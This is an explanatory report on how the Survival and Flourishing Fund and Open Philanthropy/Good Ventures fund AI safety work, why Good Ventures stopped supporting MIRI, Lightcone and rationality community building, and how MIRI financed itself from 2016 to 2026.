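# Organizations the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported after larger funders withdrew

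## What are the two funders, and who decides what each one supports?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a program through which the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, with a few other donors, gives money to organizations concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Most of the money goes to AI safety, which is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest funder of that work.

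Over several years, Open Philanthropy stopped funding a number of organizations in the field, sometimes because its staff doubted the value of the work and sometimes because the foundation that pays for most of its grants no longer wanted to fund that kind of work. Several of these organizations turned to SFF. The best known are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Lightcone Infrastructure, both close to the rationality community, the people and institutions around the web forum LessWrong who are interested in better reasoning and the risks of AI. People often say that SFF became their main funder. Checking this requires comparing the amounts each funder gave, which are hard to interpret without knowing how the funders work.

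### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna started Good Ventures, a foundation, in 2011. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana. Tuna, his wife, has led the couple's giving since 2011.

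Open Philanthropy's staff pick fields to work in, look for promising groups (more often through their own research than through open applications), investigate them and write recommendations. Good Ventures holds most of the money and pays the grants the staff recommend. It can refuse, so a group could persuade the staff and still not get a grant.

The two are less separate than their division of labor suggests. Moskovitz sits on Open Philanthropy's board, and he and Tuna are its main funders, according to Open Philanthropy's profile *Dustin Moskovitz*. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the couple's donations at more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and more than $4 billion in all, with about $10 billion still in Good Ventures and another $11 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune. AI is one of about a dozen causes, and global health has received the largest share of the couple's giving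 so far.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa, became a founding engineer at Skype and bought cryptocurrency early. Liron Shapira (2026), who was one of SFF's evaluators that year, writes in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn led early investment rounds in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic and is now one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021, so part of the wealth behind both funders comes from a company whose technology their grantees worry about.

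Before SFF existed, a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) made grants from Tallinn's donations. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had co-founded BERI, set up SFF to take over some of that work, and in 2019 BERI gave it about $2 million of Tallinn's money to start. Critch had also been a research fellow at MIRI and a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, two of the groups that would later depend on SFF.

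The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, organizes their evaluation and publishes recommendations, and donors then make the gifts. SFF's own account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation funded its 2019 grants. From 2020, SFF's list of grants includes individual donors alongside that account, mostly Tallinn and sometimes others such as the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, builds the software and runs the operations.

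The evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, are outsiders who serve for one round at a time. Tallinn picks candidates with some input from others, then makes the final selection using rules of thumb and some randomness, aiming for a range of views and a mix of new and returning people. Twelve served in 2025, three of them anonymously. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he has served in four rounds. He says SFF expects about 30 hours of work from each recommender and that he regularly spends more. The 2026 round brought more than 200 applications, and he thought the process "was clearly breaking down" under that number. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, employs roughly 70 people to work on AI safety grants.

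SFF uses its recommenders' opinions to set grant amounts through the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good another dollar would do, given what the applicant already has. Suppose a recommender has $200,000 to give, and she values the first $100,000 for group X at 10 points per dollar, the next $100,000 for X at 4, and the first $100,000 for group Y at 6. She gives $100,000 to X and then $100,000 to Y. The software has all the recommenders take turns, each giving to the best remaining use of money by her own curves. If a colleague has already funded X's first $100,000, more money for X is worth only 4 points per dollar to her, so she gives to Y first. A group doesn't need support from a majority, so one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to fund it.

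Recommenders choose the groups, but Tallinn strongly influences how much money each recommender directs. He draws curves too, showing how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. He can revise them during the round and adjust the grants themselves at the end. This had a large effect in 2025. Besides its main panel of six, SFF ran two panels of three, a "Freedom Track" concerned with concentrations of power and a "Fairness Track" concerned with people who have little power. It had estimated $2 million to $4 million for each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) attributes $13.99 million to the Freedom recommenders and $1.8 million to the Fairness recommenders.

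Tallinn has influence at two other points. He or an advisor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chooses the people who approve "speculation grants", which are quick advances that SFF later counts toward its recommendations. Applicants are guaranteed evaluation only if they first win one of these grants, and more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Since 2024, SFF has also had an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications. Its members are Tallinn, SFF's advisors and a few anonymous voters.

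### How much each one gives

SFF began small and has grown unevenly. Adding up the rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and in its later announcements for 2025 and 2026, gives these totals:

| Year | SFF grant rounds, total |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
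| 2025 | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | $63.6 million (main round only) |

The 2023 figure includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program in which Tallinn was also the largest donor. The totals leave out the Initiative Committee.

A 2026 survey of AI safety funders compares SFF's $35 million for 2025 with about $400 million from Coefficient Giving. SFF announced that it had recommended $34.33 million and expected to distribute $34.92 million, because some advances had exceeded the final recommendations. About $9.7 million of the recommended amount depended on recipients raising money elsewhere. SFF also funds biosecurity, longevity research and other causes, but about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

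The $400 million figure is less certain. It is the total of the 226 grants on Coefficient Giving's public list for 2025 under two headings, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, so it excludes unpublished grants and may include some that have little to do with AI. It looks high next to the roughly $600 million that Moskovitz and Tuna gave to all causes in fiscal 2025, although fiscal and calendar years differ and other donors also give through Coefficient Giving. Even half of $400 million would be about seven times what SFF gave to AI.

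Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That grant is slightly larger than the total SFF recommended in 2025. SFF's support for Redwood in the first half of 2022 was $1,274,000.

In 2026 the two sources of money began to overlap. SFF had expected its main round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million, but the total was $63.64 million. Its grant table for the round lists two donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz. If the amounts are in the same order as the names, Moskovitz gave about $29 million and Tallinn about $34 million, of which about $9 million was conditional. On that reading, Tallinn's share was almost exactly the size of the 2025 round, so nearly all of the growth came from Moskovitz. SFF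 lists Moskovitz by name and does not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. His largest grant, $3,011,000, went to Lightcone, which Open Philanthropy had stopped funding.

Coefficient Giving was also growing. The same survey includes a guess that the funder's AI safety grants would reach about $1 billion in 2026. SFF's main round, including Moskovitz's money, would then be about a sixteenth of that.

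### The kinds of grant

Most of SFF's grants are for general support, so the organization may spend the money on any of its work. Tallinn's $5,000 grant to the Center for Applied Rationality in 2026 was general support, and so was the much larger sum for Lightcone. A grant for one project doesn't directly help pay the rent or the salaries of people who work on something else.

A funder that has decided to leave may make an exit grant, a last payment meant to give the organization time to find other money. For example, a foundation that has been giving a group $1 million a year might give it a final $500,000 and announce that it won't renew the grant. If the foundation was the group's only source of money, the group would have six months of runway, the time an organization can operate on the money it has.

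In 2025 SFF introduced matching pledges, which are promises to add a set sum for each dollar that others donate, up to a limit. At a rate of two to one, an outside gift of $100,000 brings in another $200,000. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI that year, but $1,392,000 of that was a pledge, so most of the sum depended on MIRI finding other donors. The software gave a boost to applicants who accepted such terms. SFF says it wants recipients to become less dependent on it. Pledges also make it harder to count who paid for what, since one recommendation can appear as a large SFF grant in one table and as a smaller receipt in the recipient's accounts.

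Recusal means excluding a recommender from judging an applicant because of a conflict of interest. SFF's recommenders declare their conflicts at the start of a round and then vote on them together. Conflicts are common because the field is small. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president, were both recommenders in 2025, when MIRI was an applicant. Recusal would exclude them from judging MIRI but let them judge the other applicants.

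### The organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000. For most of its history, MIRI worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed reasoning systems are. It now mainly argues to the public and to governments that nobody should build superintelligent AI. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California.

Two smaller groups belong to the same community. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning and decision-making techniques at workshops. AI Impacts studies how AI may develop and is best known for its surveys of what machine learning researchers expect.

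SFF had funded all four organizations before they needed replacement money. In the third quarter of 2019, it gave $110,000 to CFAR and $260,000 to the LessWrong team that later became Lightcone. AI Impacts received $70,000 in the following quarter, and MIRI received $340,000 from SFF's account, Tallinn and McCaleb in the first half of 2020. The later, larger grants therefore came from people who already knew the applicants.

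SFF's grant table has one column for the organization SFF chose to support and another for the charity that receives the money. Adding up SFF's grants to these groups requires checking both, because small projects without their own charitable status often use a larger nonprofit as host. This is why CFAR received Lightcone's grants in 2021 and 2022. In 2026 the charity column lists $851,000 for MIRI, but $351,000 of that was for AI Impacts and $500,000 was for the Eisenstat Research Program, a separate project that MIRI hosts. The 2026 table has no grant for MIRI's own work.

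## Why did the larger funder stop supporting these organizations?

A foundation may drop a group because its staff doubt the group's work, because it has changed its strategy, or because the donor doesn't want to answer for what the group does. The reason matters to anyone considering replacing the money. If Open Philanthropy's staff had studied a group and found its research weak, a new donor would have to ask whether they were right. There would be little evidence about the research if Moskovitz just didn't want to be associated with the group.

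Of these organizations, MIRI is the one Open Philanthropy most clearly doubted. Open Philanthropy's staff had reservations about MIRI's research years before Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024.

Outside the rationality community, a change in strategy led Open Philanthropy to give up its program funding university clubs devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group* explains that these clubs take an unusual amount of effort to fund well, so Open Philanthropy was handing the program back to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had run it before 2022. It adds that the move suited Good Ventures' wish for fewer strategies, but that Good Ventures was not leaving the area.

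Lightcone lost its support mainly because the donor, Moskovitz, was unwilling to keep funding it. He argued publicly with Lightcone's head about it, so the evidence about his reasons is unusually good.

### The 2024 decision

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and by default would not take on new causes in the near term. It said the areas it was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one program. It had expanded quickly, and each new area had taken more of its leaders' time than planned. It now wanted fewer strategies, all of which its leaders believed in and had the energy to follow. Good Ventures also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was probably giving up significant opportunities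 to do good.

Five percent of the couple's giving at their fiscal 2025 rate would be roughly $30 million, more than the total of SFF's rounds in 2024. Some of what Good Ventures dropped was animal welfare work that SFF was unlikely to fund, but a cut that was minor for Good Ventures could still be too large for SFF to make up.

Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas. In Berger (2024), *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and invited other donors to support research on "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. In the comments, readers worked out that the list also included wild animal welfare, the welfare of shrimp and other invertebrates, and gene editing. The comments also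 made clear that Good Ventures would stop funding rationality community building.

Groups outside the rationalist community also had to find new donors, including for work unrelated to AI. A staff member at the research organization Rethink Priorities wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that Good Ventures had funded much of the group's work over the previous 18 months, including its research on shrimp and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, agreed to fund the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

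Open Philanthropy was changing direction at the same time. According to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Good Ventures was nearing the rate of spending its founders needed to give away their fortune in their lifetimes, and Open Philanthropy began working seriously to advise other funders. All of this was a change of strategy on the official account, but Moskovitz's own comments were more specific.

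### What Moskovitz said

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, suspected that Good Ventures' "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna didn't find some of these areas valuable, and that they also disliked work that hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in ways that could have downsides for them. Moskovitz answered that he did think the areas were valuable, at least in expectation, but that Habryka was basically right about the downsides, which he thought affected effective altruism as a whole as well as him and Tuna. For example, he thought research on digital minds could lead people to think AI safety is about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

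Moskovitz later withdrew his agreement because readers thought he was worried only about bad publicity. He said that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were more limited than money. He was willing to accept some of these burdens when he felt strongly about the work, and he gave the example of his anxiety about retribution for the couple's political spending. He was much less sure that money was better spent on insects than on chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred that someone who cared about insects take over.

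He also thought that donors remain responsible for how their money is used after they give it away. One commenter suggested that Good Ventures give a large sum to an independent organization that would choose its own grants, so that nobody could blame Good Ventures for them. Moskovitz said he had once proposed this himself, and his team had called the idea naive. In 2019 he and Tuna had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but people in the city still blamed him for the group's support of Boudin, and a public clarification had changed few minds.

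Moskovitz objected to the rationality community's practice of "decoupling", or judging a claim separately from the person who makes it and that person's other opinions. He thought it had become a kind of purity test, in which people with fringe views were welcome as long as they had at least one unpopular opinion that was true. He didn't want to find out again that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. Another commenter guessed that he was thinking of Manifest, a forecasting conference held at Lighthaven, and pointed out that it was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Habryka replied that rationalists are very selective about whom they come to respect. He also said he had found many people on LessWrong despicable, but that someone running a discussion forum should let readers reach their own conclusions.

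Moskovitz said Good Ventures had first tried refusing particular grants and keeping the rest. But his impression of a group when he approved a grant hadn't predicted whether he would later regret it, he couldn't know every grantee, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to rely on it. So he stopped funding some areas entirely. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if its expected benefits seem to outweigh its expected harms.

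That remark matters more than anything in the official announcement because Moskovitz's refusal was decisive, and he did not claim that Lightcone's work was bad.

### Was it a fair decision?

Moskovitz has a good case. The money is his, he told grantees to look for donors who share their beliefs, and he wanted those donors to exist. It is hard to see why he should keep funding a community whose norms he dislikes, particularly when strangers hold him responsible for what its members do. In *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, a forum thread by a researcher, a commenter who is evidently Moskovitz added that a funder has very little control over the people it supports. The commenter wrote that a funder can withhold money afterward, hurting its standing in the community, but couldn't have stopped Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, from going on podcasts.

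Habryka's best objection was that the decision amounted to a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. Good Ventures had announced that it was concentrating on fewer priorities, but AI safety remained one of them, and Lightcone worked on AI safety. Moskovitz largely conceded the point, saying he had needed "broad strokes" to get rid of the areas that were causing trouble. Habryka accepted that nobody had lied, but thought Berger's post should have been clearer about this.

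It is less clear whether the decision would achieve its purpose. One commenter observed that most press criticism had been about FTX and work on catastrophic risks from AI, which Good Ventures would keep funding. Moskovitz agreed that the attention would continue but said he expected less of it. Habryka thought Moskovitz could give money without defending each gift, just as other billionaires buy yachts without explaining them. This seems too optimistic, given what happened with Boudin.

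They also disagreed about the effect on other donors. Habryka believed that the kind of unusual work Good Ventures was leaving had helped attract Tallinn, McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to these causes. Moskovitz doubted that they would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's grants, and he thought the community's reputation might be keeping a larger number of donors away. Neither had data on this. SFF's existence is some evidence for Habryka's view, since Tallinn did keep paying for the work, but there would be no record of the donors who stayed away.

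### Did Open Philanthropy's staff still want to fund Lightcone?

Habryka later told potential donors that, as far as he knew, most of the Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety and existential risk thought LessWrong was very much worth funding and Lightcone's other projects were at least promising. He said they could no longer recommend Lightcone to Good Ventures because Good Ventures would refuse groups that did almost any rationality community building, even as a small part of their work.

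Habryka's account needs checking because he was asking for money when he wrote it and has strong feelings about the funder. In his exchange with Moskovitz, he said he thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world".

Much of what the funders said agrees with Habryka. In the comments under Berger's post, he predicted that most staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants, and he called this a huge shift. The person who replied, evidently Berger, accepted "non-trivial" and called "huge" a judgment call. Berger also confirmed that Good Ventures had made the decision without deferring to Open Philanthropy on the costs and benefits. Moskovitz told Habryka that many people at Open Philanthropy "definitely agree with you" and wanted to keep working with him.

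One anonymous commenter who had talked to people close to Open Philanthropy's leadership suspected that some of the leaders didn't want to support the dropped areas either. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in another discussion that even its AI team often disagreed about which grants were good enough, and that it had never decided by majority vote. Habryka's phrase "most staff" may therefore accurately describe the opinions he had heard but not reliably indicate which grants the staff would have made.

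Habryka's own history with Open Philanthropy is the strongest reason for caution. He wrote that about 14 months before the exchange (around April 2023), Open Philanthropy had refused to fund any of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong, after six months of delay and before he had finished explaining what he wanted. The rejected projects included his work on tools for distributing money, including SFF's and Lightspeed Grants, and he had the impression that the staff considered this work a waste of time. He admitted it wasn't crazy for them to think Tallinn was in a better position to pay for it.

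The staff had already turned down part of Lightcone's work on its merits, or at least because they thought someone else should fund it, more than a year before Moskovitz ruled out the whole organization. Habryka's claim is well supported for LessWrong but weaker for the rest of Lightcone.

The 2023 refusal also affected Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka intended to bring in large donors besides Tallinn. He said he stopped working on it in large part because Open Philanthropy had cut the money. One commenter doubted that a program paid for by Open Philanthropy would have been much of an alternative to it, though Habryka had asked only for development and operating costs. Moskovitz said he regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of responsibility.

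### The collapse of FTX

FTX's collapse in November 2022 had already ended the FTX Future Fund, one of Lightcone's three largest funders. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sought to recover money that the Future Fund had given Lightcone. For a short time before the collapse, groups that Open Philanthropy turned down could apply to the Future Fund, a second very rich funder with similar interests. Moskovitz said that while FTX was around he had felt the field was on its way to having several major donors, and that he became fixated on the problem once it was gone. The collapse also made his own position more uncomfortable and gave him another reason to be careful, because outsiders now associated him with Bankman-Fried's beliefs. About five months after the collapse, Open Philanthropy refused to fund Lightcone's projects outside LessWrong, and Good Ventures' wider withdrawal followed in 2024.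 Some people saw a risk in having many donors. One commenter thought that the Future Fund had given money too quickly to projects that looked bad, and that a field with more independent funders would find it harder to prevent this.

### How much harder it became to get money

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was a recommender in SFF's 2024 round. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2025), which first appeared in December 2024, he estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. He also listed, using his own categories, the kinds of work that Good Ventures didn't fund or didn't fund fully.

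| Work | Todd's account of the position in late 2024 |
|---|---|
| The rationality community, including LessWrong, Lightcone, CFAR, MIRI and the summer program SPARC | Good Ventures had stopped funding it |
| Many Republican-leaning think tanks | Good Ventures had stopped funding them |
| Digital sentience and the regulation of explosive growth | Good Ventures had stopped funding this work |
| Outreach to high school students | Good Ventures had stopped funding it |
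| Many think tanks outside the United States | They didn't want to appear influenced by an American organization |
| Technical safety nonprofits such as FAR AI | They received money, but probably too little, partly because Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring for this area |
| Political campaigns | Foundations can't contribute to them |
| Most agent foundations research | Open Philanthropy judged it below its funding bar |
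| Nuclear security | Open Philanthropy considered it less cost-effective on average than AI work |

MIRI fits two rows of this table. Good Ventures had stopped funding the rationality community, which MIRI belongs to, and Open Philanthropy was also unenthusiastic about the research MIRI was best known for. Making the community eligible again would not by itself have restored MIRI's grants. AI Impacts isn't on the list.

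Todd guessed that many of these organizations could apply for only about 25 percent of the philanthropic money in the field. Good Ventures said it was withdrawing from less than 10 percent of any one program. Both figures can be right, because a fairly small number of groups lost access to most of the money.

He also estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round. A funding bar is the least amount of good per dollar that a funder will accept. The estimate most naturally means that SFF's bar was that much higher than Good Ventures'. For example, if Good Ventures funded anything that did at least 10 units of good per dollar, SFF's bar would be between 15 and 30. A group that did 12 units per dollar would get a grant from Good Ventures if it were eligible, but not from SFF.

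Todd showed no calculation for either number. He called the 25 percent a guess and based his estimate of the bar on what he had seen as a recommender. He had a close view of the SFF round, but he would have had to judge Good Ventures' bar from outside. The rest of what he reported, however, suggests that SFF was short of money. It allocated more than $19 million in a round first planned at $5 million to $15 million, then published a list of organizations that would have received more if it had another $5 million or $10 million. Todd warned that the recommenders had thought less carefully about that list.

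His view of Lightcone was close to the Open Philanthropy staff's. He thought that LessWrong had been a cost-effective way to build a movement, and that the value of the conference campus depended more on what one thought of the Bay Area rationality community. He listed Lightcone among several groups that could use more money, some of which had nothing to do with rationalism. The Center for AI Safety, which had no Open Philanthropy money at the time, received $1.1 million from SFF, and its political arm received $1.6 million. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had not received Open Philanthropy funding recently either. Lightcone and MIRI were competing for SFF's limited money with larger and better-connected organizations that also needed it.

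Open Philanthropy could still recommend excluded groups to donors other than Good Ventures. In late 2024 its staff said they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from such donors in the past year, some of it to organizations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. But those donors declined most of the recommendations, and each could have their own restrictions.

### Do the restrictions still hold?

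Good Ventures has loosened some of its restrictions. On October 1, 2025, Berger announced that it was open again to work on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term strategy. He didn't mention rationality community building. In late 2025, Habryka was still telling donors that political or institutional constraints prevented many of Lightcone's earlier funders from supporting it.

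Moskovitz later appears to have given to Lightcone through SFF's 2026 round. Because the grant went through SFF, it doesn't show that Coefficient Giving can again recommend Lightcone to Good Ventures. He probably wasn't using SFF to distance himself from Lightcone, since SFF publishes his name and in 2024 he had rejected the idea that using an intermediary would free him from responsibility. He may have changed his mind about Lightcone, or he may find the burden easier to bear when Tallinn and others share it, as he had said he hoped they would.

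## How did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pay for its work after Open Philanthropy's grants ended?

MIRI paid for its work mostly from savings. Open Philanthropy made its last grant to MIRI in February 2020, and the money was meant to last two years. By May 2021, two donors with cryptocurrency fortunes had given MIRI about $20 million, and MIRI was still drawing on those gifts in 2025. That year SFF offered MIRI $1,607,000, its largest sum so far and a little less than a quarter of what MIRI expected to spend for the year.

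### What Open Philanthropy gave, and why

Open Philanthropy made five grants to MIRI, worth $14,756,250 in all.

| Date | Amount | Term | Basis for the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff review, with strong reservations about the research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive outside review of one result, and a plan to cover about half of MIRI's budget |
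| June 2018 | $150,000 | Not stated | Stipends for people moving into AI safety |
| February 2019, raised that November | $2,652,500 | Two years | Averaged votes of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Averaged votes of the same committee |

In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research so hard to judge that it organized a review of five results that MIRI considered especially good. Most dealt with how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it doesn't have time to check. Seven professors, a graduate student and four technical advisors took part. The advisors included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

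Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisors strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems.

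MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it was making progress, because they wouldn't have time to discuss the work enough to understand it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this and said it had no compelling alternative. Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisors, which is some reason to think familiarity helped. Still, a funder can't give much weight to research that only people close to it can appreciate, and Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced after much effort.

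Open Philanthropy's staff felt they could defend any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The higher sum would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. They settled on $500,000, partly because they were unsure of their assessment and partly because MIRI had drawn attention early to the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values. They also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of that problem. They expected to renew the grant after a year, but wrote that they were unlikely to keep renewing it two or three years later without a stronger case for the research.

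The increase came sooner than planned. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher whom at least one close advisor considered outstanding had written a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Second, Open Philanthropy had made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an unusually strong endorsement. The staff remained skeptical of the research overall, but were more confident that it had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

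The 2018 grant was for a side project, in which Open Philanthropy paid for stipends so that programmers and other technical people could leave their jobs and spend three to six months moving into AI safety. Open Philanthropy also sent money through MIRI for AI Impacts, a group MIRI hosted, including $100,000 over two years from Open Philanthropy and $50,000 listed in Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)*. These sums did not pay for MIRI's own work.

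### Who decided the later grants

By 2019, Open Philanthropy's staff were struggling to decide how much to give their largest grantees in effective altruism, so they handed the question to a committee of staff and outside advisors. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how the members read material from each organization, met to discuss it, and voted on how to divide a set budget. They could also vote to save part of it for later. Each grant was the average of the members' votes.

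If three members are dividing $10 million and assign MIRI $4 million, $2 million and nothing, MIRI gets $2 million. The member who wanted to give nothing lowers the grant but can't block it.

Open Philanthropy said it had tried this because it wasn't giving these organizations as much oversight as it wanted to, and because individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations went deeper than they did. Anyone who gave to MIRI because of Open Philanthropy's grants would have been relying on less scrutiny than the size of those grants suggested.

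MIRI received its two largest annual rates of support through this committee, with little written explanation. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says only that the staff saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's votes set the amount. Open Philanthropy repeated this almost word for word for the $7.7 million grant in 2020. In 2016, it had published thousands of words about a grant one-fifteenth that size. Nothing it wrote suggests that the staff had changed their minds about the research, so the larger grants probably reflected the committee's views, MIRI's growing budget, or both.

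MIRI (2020) announced that its new grant from Open Philanthropy and the second half of the 2019 grant together came to $4.38 million a year for two years, about 60 percent of its predicted budgets. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to supply $1.46 million of the new grant through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders supplied his share. Good Ventures paid the remaining $6,243,750, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*.

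### Why there was no grant after 2020

Open Philanthropy's pages about the MIRI grants and the committee don't explain why the grants ended, and neither do MIRI's later announcements about its finances. It isn't clear that Open Philanthropy ever turned down a request, since MIRI may not have asked for more money.

MIRI didn't need a new grant when the 2020 grant ran out. At the end of 2021 it had $29.6 million, enough for more than four years at that year's rate of spending. It was also cutting back the alignment research that Open Philanthropy had mainly been funding. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy closed the committee that had set the earlier grant amounts and gave its work to two new teams. Any renewal would then have required new people to fund an organization with large reserves and no settled plan. Earlier doubts about MIRI's research probably also made renewal less likely, although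 Open Philanthropy had made four more grants despite them.

Good Ventures' 2024 decision to stop funding rationality community building came too late to be the original reason the grants ended. The period covered by the last grant had ended about two and a half years earlier. The decision may explain why MIRI didn't return to Open Philanthropy when its savings began to shrink.

### Income, spending and reserves, 2016 to 2026

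The figures through 2024 are from MIRI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and later figures are from MIRI's announcements. Reserves here are net assets, or what MIRI owned minus what it owed.

| Year | Donations | Large gifts and grants | Spending | Reserves at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.3M | Open Philanthropy $0.5M; Blake Borgeson $0.3M | $1.8M | $3.1M |
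| 2017 | $5.8M | Open Philanthropy $3.75M; anonymous cryptocurrency investor $1.0M | $2.1M | $7.6M |
| 2018 | $5.5M | Open Philanthropy $0.15M | $3.7M | $8.9M |
| 2019 | $4.5M | Open Philanthropy $2.65M | $6.1M | $8.6M |
| 2020 | $7.6M | Open Philanthropy $7.7M; SFF $0.34M; BERI $0.3M; Long-Term Future Fund $0.1M | $7.7M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $25.8M | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor $15.6M; Vitalik Buterin $4.4M | $6.8M | $29.6M |
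| 2022 | $1.6M | Not itemized | $5.3M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $1.2M | Not itemized | $6.9M | $19.7M |
| 2024 | $0.6M | Not itemized | $6.5M | $15.2M |
| 2025 | $3.4M (fundraiser only) | SFF $1.6M, included in the fundraiser | $7.1M (forecast) | About $13M, counting the fundraiser |
| 2026 | $12.9M (early gifts only) | Dustin Moskovitz $10M; anonymous donor $2.9M | $8M (budget) | About $26M after the early gifts, before the year's spending |

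The table lists each grant under the year it was awarded, but MIRI didn't always book the whole sum that year. The 2020 grant was larger than all the donations MIRI reported for 2020, so part of it must have counted as income later. MIRI's estimate of $4.38 million a year suggests that Open Philanthropy paid for about 57 percent of MIRI's actual spending in 2020 and 64 percent in 2021.

### The cryptocurrency gifts

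The larger gift came from an anonymous investor who had already given MIRI about $1 million in 2017. This time the donor gave MKR, a token used to govern the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO, and MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Buterin's gift of ether, the currency of Ethereum, was worth $4,378,159 and arrived unexpectedly the day before the announcement.

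Because of the time limit, the first gift worked like a smaller version of Open Philanthropy's support. It could cover about 39 percent of MIRI's spending from 2021 through 2024 and most of its spending in 2025.

MIRI spent $18.7 million from 2022 through 2024, of which $13.4 million came from savings. Donors gave $3.4 million, and MIRI earned the other $1.9 million, mostly from investments. In 2024 its investment income was $619,340, slightly more than the $595,907 it received in donations.

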